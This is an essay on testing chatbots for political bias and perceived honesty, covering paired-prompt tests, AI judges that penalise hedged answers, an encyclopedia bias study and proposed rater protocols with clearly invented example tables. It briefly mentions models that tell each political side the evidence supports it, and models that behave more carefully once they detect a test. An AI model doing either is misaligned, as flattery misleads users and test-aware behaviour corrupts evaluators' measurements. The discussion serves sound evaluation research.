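On disputed topics, a developer can make the same request from opposing political sides and compare the answers. Tone affects the result only if it differs between the sides, so a chatbot that is curt with both can do as well as one that is friendly to both. Anthropic and OpenAI both published political-bias tests in 2025 that vary the slant of the prompt. xAI's test compares answers to opposing framings of one question, and counts an answer as biased if it frames the facts more favourably to one side or gives an opinion where the model should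 stay neutral. xAI reports a bias rate of 20.4% for Grok 4.5, but does not separate slanted facts from stated opinions. The behaviour section of the Grok 4.6 model card gives no bias rate.

A chatbot can treat both sides equally without being neutral. For example, it might tell supporters of a carbon tax that the evidence supports them, and then tell opponents the same. It would get a perfect score on a test that compared only helpfulness and warmth. To catch this kind of sycophancy, the test would also have to check whether the two answers contradict each other on the facts.

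The wording of the questions can also create a slant. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared prompts made by inserting political phrases into templates with prompts a language model wrote to imitate real users. When the user was supposed to be neutral, the templated prompts made models seem to lean further in the direction the inserted phrase suggested. A developer could then blame the model for a bias that came from the question. Some mirrored positions also make little sense. Chalkidis objects to "climate change is good," a position used in an earlier test, because no meaningful group supports it.

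Templates are also easy to recognise as tests. When people ranked three prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them, they put the templated one first 24.7% of the time and the real one 39.2%. When AI models did the ranking, the figures were 15.5% and 39.5%. A model that detects a test may answer more carefully than it would for a user, though Chalkidis did not check this.

A single, averaged neutrality score can hide bias that results for each issue would show. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. Many models that looked moderate overall had strongly partisan positions that cancelled out. A model might be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

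### Tone in the definition of neutrality

A test can reward a style because its definition of neutrality includes style. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared articles about 1,394 politicians from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's Grok writes. Four AI models rated each article on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. Their instructions listed eight requirements for a neutral article.

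Four of these requirements mainly concern content. The article should present significant viewpoints in proportion, distinguish facts from opinions, avoid exaggerating fringe views and avoid stating seriously contested claims as fact. Three concern wording, requiring the article to use fact-focused and unpersuasive language, avoid judgemental language and keep an "even, impartial tone". The remaining requirement, to avoid taking sides, could apply to either content or wording.

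An article that listed only a politician's successes in calm prose could satisfy all three requirements about wording. One that described successes and failures fairly but called the politician a fool would fail them. Both might get the same rating for different reasons. Bluntness could raise or lower the rating, since a blunt article may avoid persuasive language but use judgemental words and leave out phrases such as "critics argue", which show the reader that a claim is contested.

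All four judges rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. Together, they found some bias in 39% of their ratings for Grokipedia, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia. To check whether their definition, based on Wikipedia's own policy, had favoured Wikipedia, Vlahos and colleagues removed it and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. The new rating was identical in 86.25% of cases.

This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the exact definition. But tone may still have influenced the ratings, because the judges may associate neutrality with an even tone without being told to. The researchers could test this by changing the tone of some of the articles but not the facts, and having the judges rate them again.

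Rating content and wording separately would be better than ignoring tone, since words such as "reckless" can favour a side. Readers could then see whether an encyclopedia had omitted facts or had only used colder or warmer words.

### AI judges and hedges

AI models grade most of these tests, so it matters whether style affects their grading. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by taking answers to factual questions and adding either a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", or an emphatic phrase, such as "I am confident that". The judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct. The table shows how often they accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

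| AI judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Most of the judges preferred plain statements and penalised hedges more than emphasis. GPT-4o wrongly rejected about a quarter of the hedged answers, even though it had the correct answer to compare them with. Larger models generally did better, but all except GPT-4 Turbo accepted fewer answers when they were hedged.

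A bias against hedging can reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time. The judge was choosing the better answer, and a user might reasonably prefer one without needless doubt. But that preference doesn't justify the bias in judges who only had to say whether an answer was correct.

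Nine people did the same marking task on a sample of 100 answers, with three people for each version. They were right 87.3% of the time for plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, though a sample this small could miss a modest effect. By contrast, the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had to look up facts for themselves and missed most errors in assertive answers. Confident wording may influence people mainly when they don't know the answer.

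The AI judges in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, though the reward models in *One Bias After Another* also gave correct answers lower scores when they were hedged. Hedging can lower a model's score on a test of correctness, but in MASK, a judge that reads a hedged statement as noncommittal won't count it as a lie. The same cautious chatbot could therefore look less accurate and more honest than it is.

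AI judges are also unreliable on questions where people disagree. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models were fairly neutral when giving their own answers, but they favoured one side much more often when scoring arguments for the two sides, even though the instructions allowed a tie.

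The arguments for one side may have been better because another copy of the same model had written them, and Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges gave weight to reasoning and presentation. With one-word answers, however, GPT-4o looked neutral because it had so little to judge and gave very low scores whichever side the answers took. A neutrality test that compares a terse chatbot with a talkative one could therefore show a difference unrelated to politics.

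In the encyclopedia study, DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of articles as neutral, while Claude rated only 25% as neutral. Using several judges reveals this kind of disagreement but doesn't remove a bias they share. Regression-based style control can't replace a better test, because it adjusts only for measured features.

### A protocol for human raters

Researchers sometimes want to measure perceived honesty itself, for instance to predict whether people will trust a chatbot. In that case, they can vary the chatbot's style to find out how much it affects the ratings.

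The first step is to write each answer in several styles. The answer about the mouldy loaf might have a plain version, a warm one and a harsh one, all stating that mould spreads below the surface and that the loaf should go in the bin. Because a hedge such as "probably" changes what the answer claims, every version should express the same degree of certainty unless the researcher is testing hedges. Yeh and colleagues' method for rewriting an answer to convey a chosen level of confidence could help to prepare these versions.

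People who don't know the purpose of the study should then list each version's claims and how strongly it states them. If the lists differ, the researcher should revise or discard that set. This step would have caught the cautious answer about sloe gin that left out the recipe.

Each rater should see one version of an answer, chosen at random. Someone who sees two versions side by side will notice that only the tone differs and may guess what the study is about. For political answers, the researcher should recruit people from both sides and report each side's ratings separately.

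The questionnaire should ask separate questions about liking, belief, honesty and neutrality. Ideally, different people would answer each question, because a good first impression can affect every rating a person gives. Raters who judge accuracy should also have a reference answer, because raters who had one were hardly affected by hedges.

Finally, the researcher should publish the effect of style next to the overall score. In this invented example, people rate the honesty of two chatbots from 1 to 7. Chatbot A normally writes bluntly and chatbot B gently.

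| | Blunt version | Gentle version |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot B | 5.4 | 4.9 |

An ordinary survey would compare A's blunt answers with B's gentle ones and put A ahead by 0.3 points. When both chatbots use the same style, B is ahead by 0.2 points. Blunt wording adds 0.5 points to either chatbot's score, which is more than B's lead. That lead still shows only that B's answers seem more honest, not that they are.

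### The missing experiment

No experiment described so far has varied an AI's bluntness while controlling for accuracy and agreement, then asked people how objective the answer was. A study could do this with factual questions that have political implications, such as whether a minimum wage rise reduced the number of jobs in a particular city. For each question, the researchers would need four claims, one true and one false in favour of each side. They would write a blunt and a gentle version of each claim, making eight texts.

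A blunt text might read, "The rise cut jobs. People who say otherwise are wrong." The gentle version could open with thanks for a good question and replace "wrong" with "mistaken." Both make the same claims with the same certainty. Everyday bluntness often also includes fewer hedges and less detail, but a study that changed those too would not isolate style.

Participants would first give their own opinion and then read one randomly assigned text. Each text would agree with some readers and contradict others, so differences between texts could not explain the effect of agreement. One group would then rate, from 1 to 7, how far the answer was guided by the facts rather than by a wish to favour one side. Other groups would rate liking, belief and honesty. Afterwards, the researchers would tell everyone which claims were false.

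Each invented result below is the blunt version's rating for perceived objectivity minus the gentle version's. A positive number means the blunt version seemed more objective.

| Answer agrees with reader, true | Agrees, false | Disagrees, true | Disagrees, false | Do people mistake bluntness for objectivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | No, they mistake gentleness for it |
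| +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | Only when they agree with the answer |
| +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | No, bluntness helps them tell true from false |

If bluntness helped answers that readers agreed with and hurt the others by the same amount, its average effect would be zero, because each reader would be equally likely to get either kind. A researcher who reported only that average would conclude style didn't matter. A researcher who instead tested only answers that readers agreed with would find an effect of 0.6 points and might think it applied to every answer.

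If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the study would need about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference of 0.3 points between blunt and gentle answers. It would need about 3,100 for the same chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference in the effect of bluntness between readers who agree and readers who disagree. A result near zero would count against the claim only if the margin of error ruled out effects big enough to matter.

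Even a clear effect in the experiment would not prove that bluntness misleads people in everyday use. The experiment would make blunt and gentle answers equally accurate, but with real chatbots, blunter answers might tend to be more accurate. Researchers could test this by collecting ordinary answers from many models, then having one group rate the answers for bluntness and another check them for errors and missing arguments.
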